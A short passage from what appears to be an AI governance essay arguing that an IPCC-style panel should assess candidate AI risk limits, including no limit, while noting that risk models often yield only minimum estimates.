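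The estimates may not be good enough. Jackson and colleagues warn that many risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their results are closer to a minimum. A minimum is often enough to compare safeguards, but a government that treated it as the full risk would set its limit too high. The panel would also have some power through its choice of candidates, as the IPCC has through its choice of pathways.

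Even so, this is the best option while AI has no equivalent of Article 2. A panel can start without a treaty, and governments that reject every candidate can say which limit they would prefer. To keep its influence in check, the panel should invite governments and outside critics to add candidates, including no limit, and assess them all in the same way.
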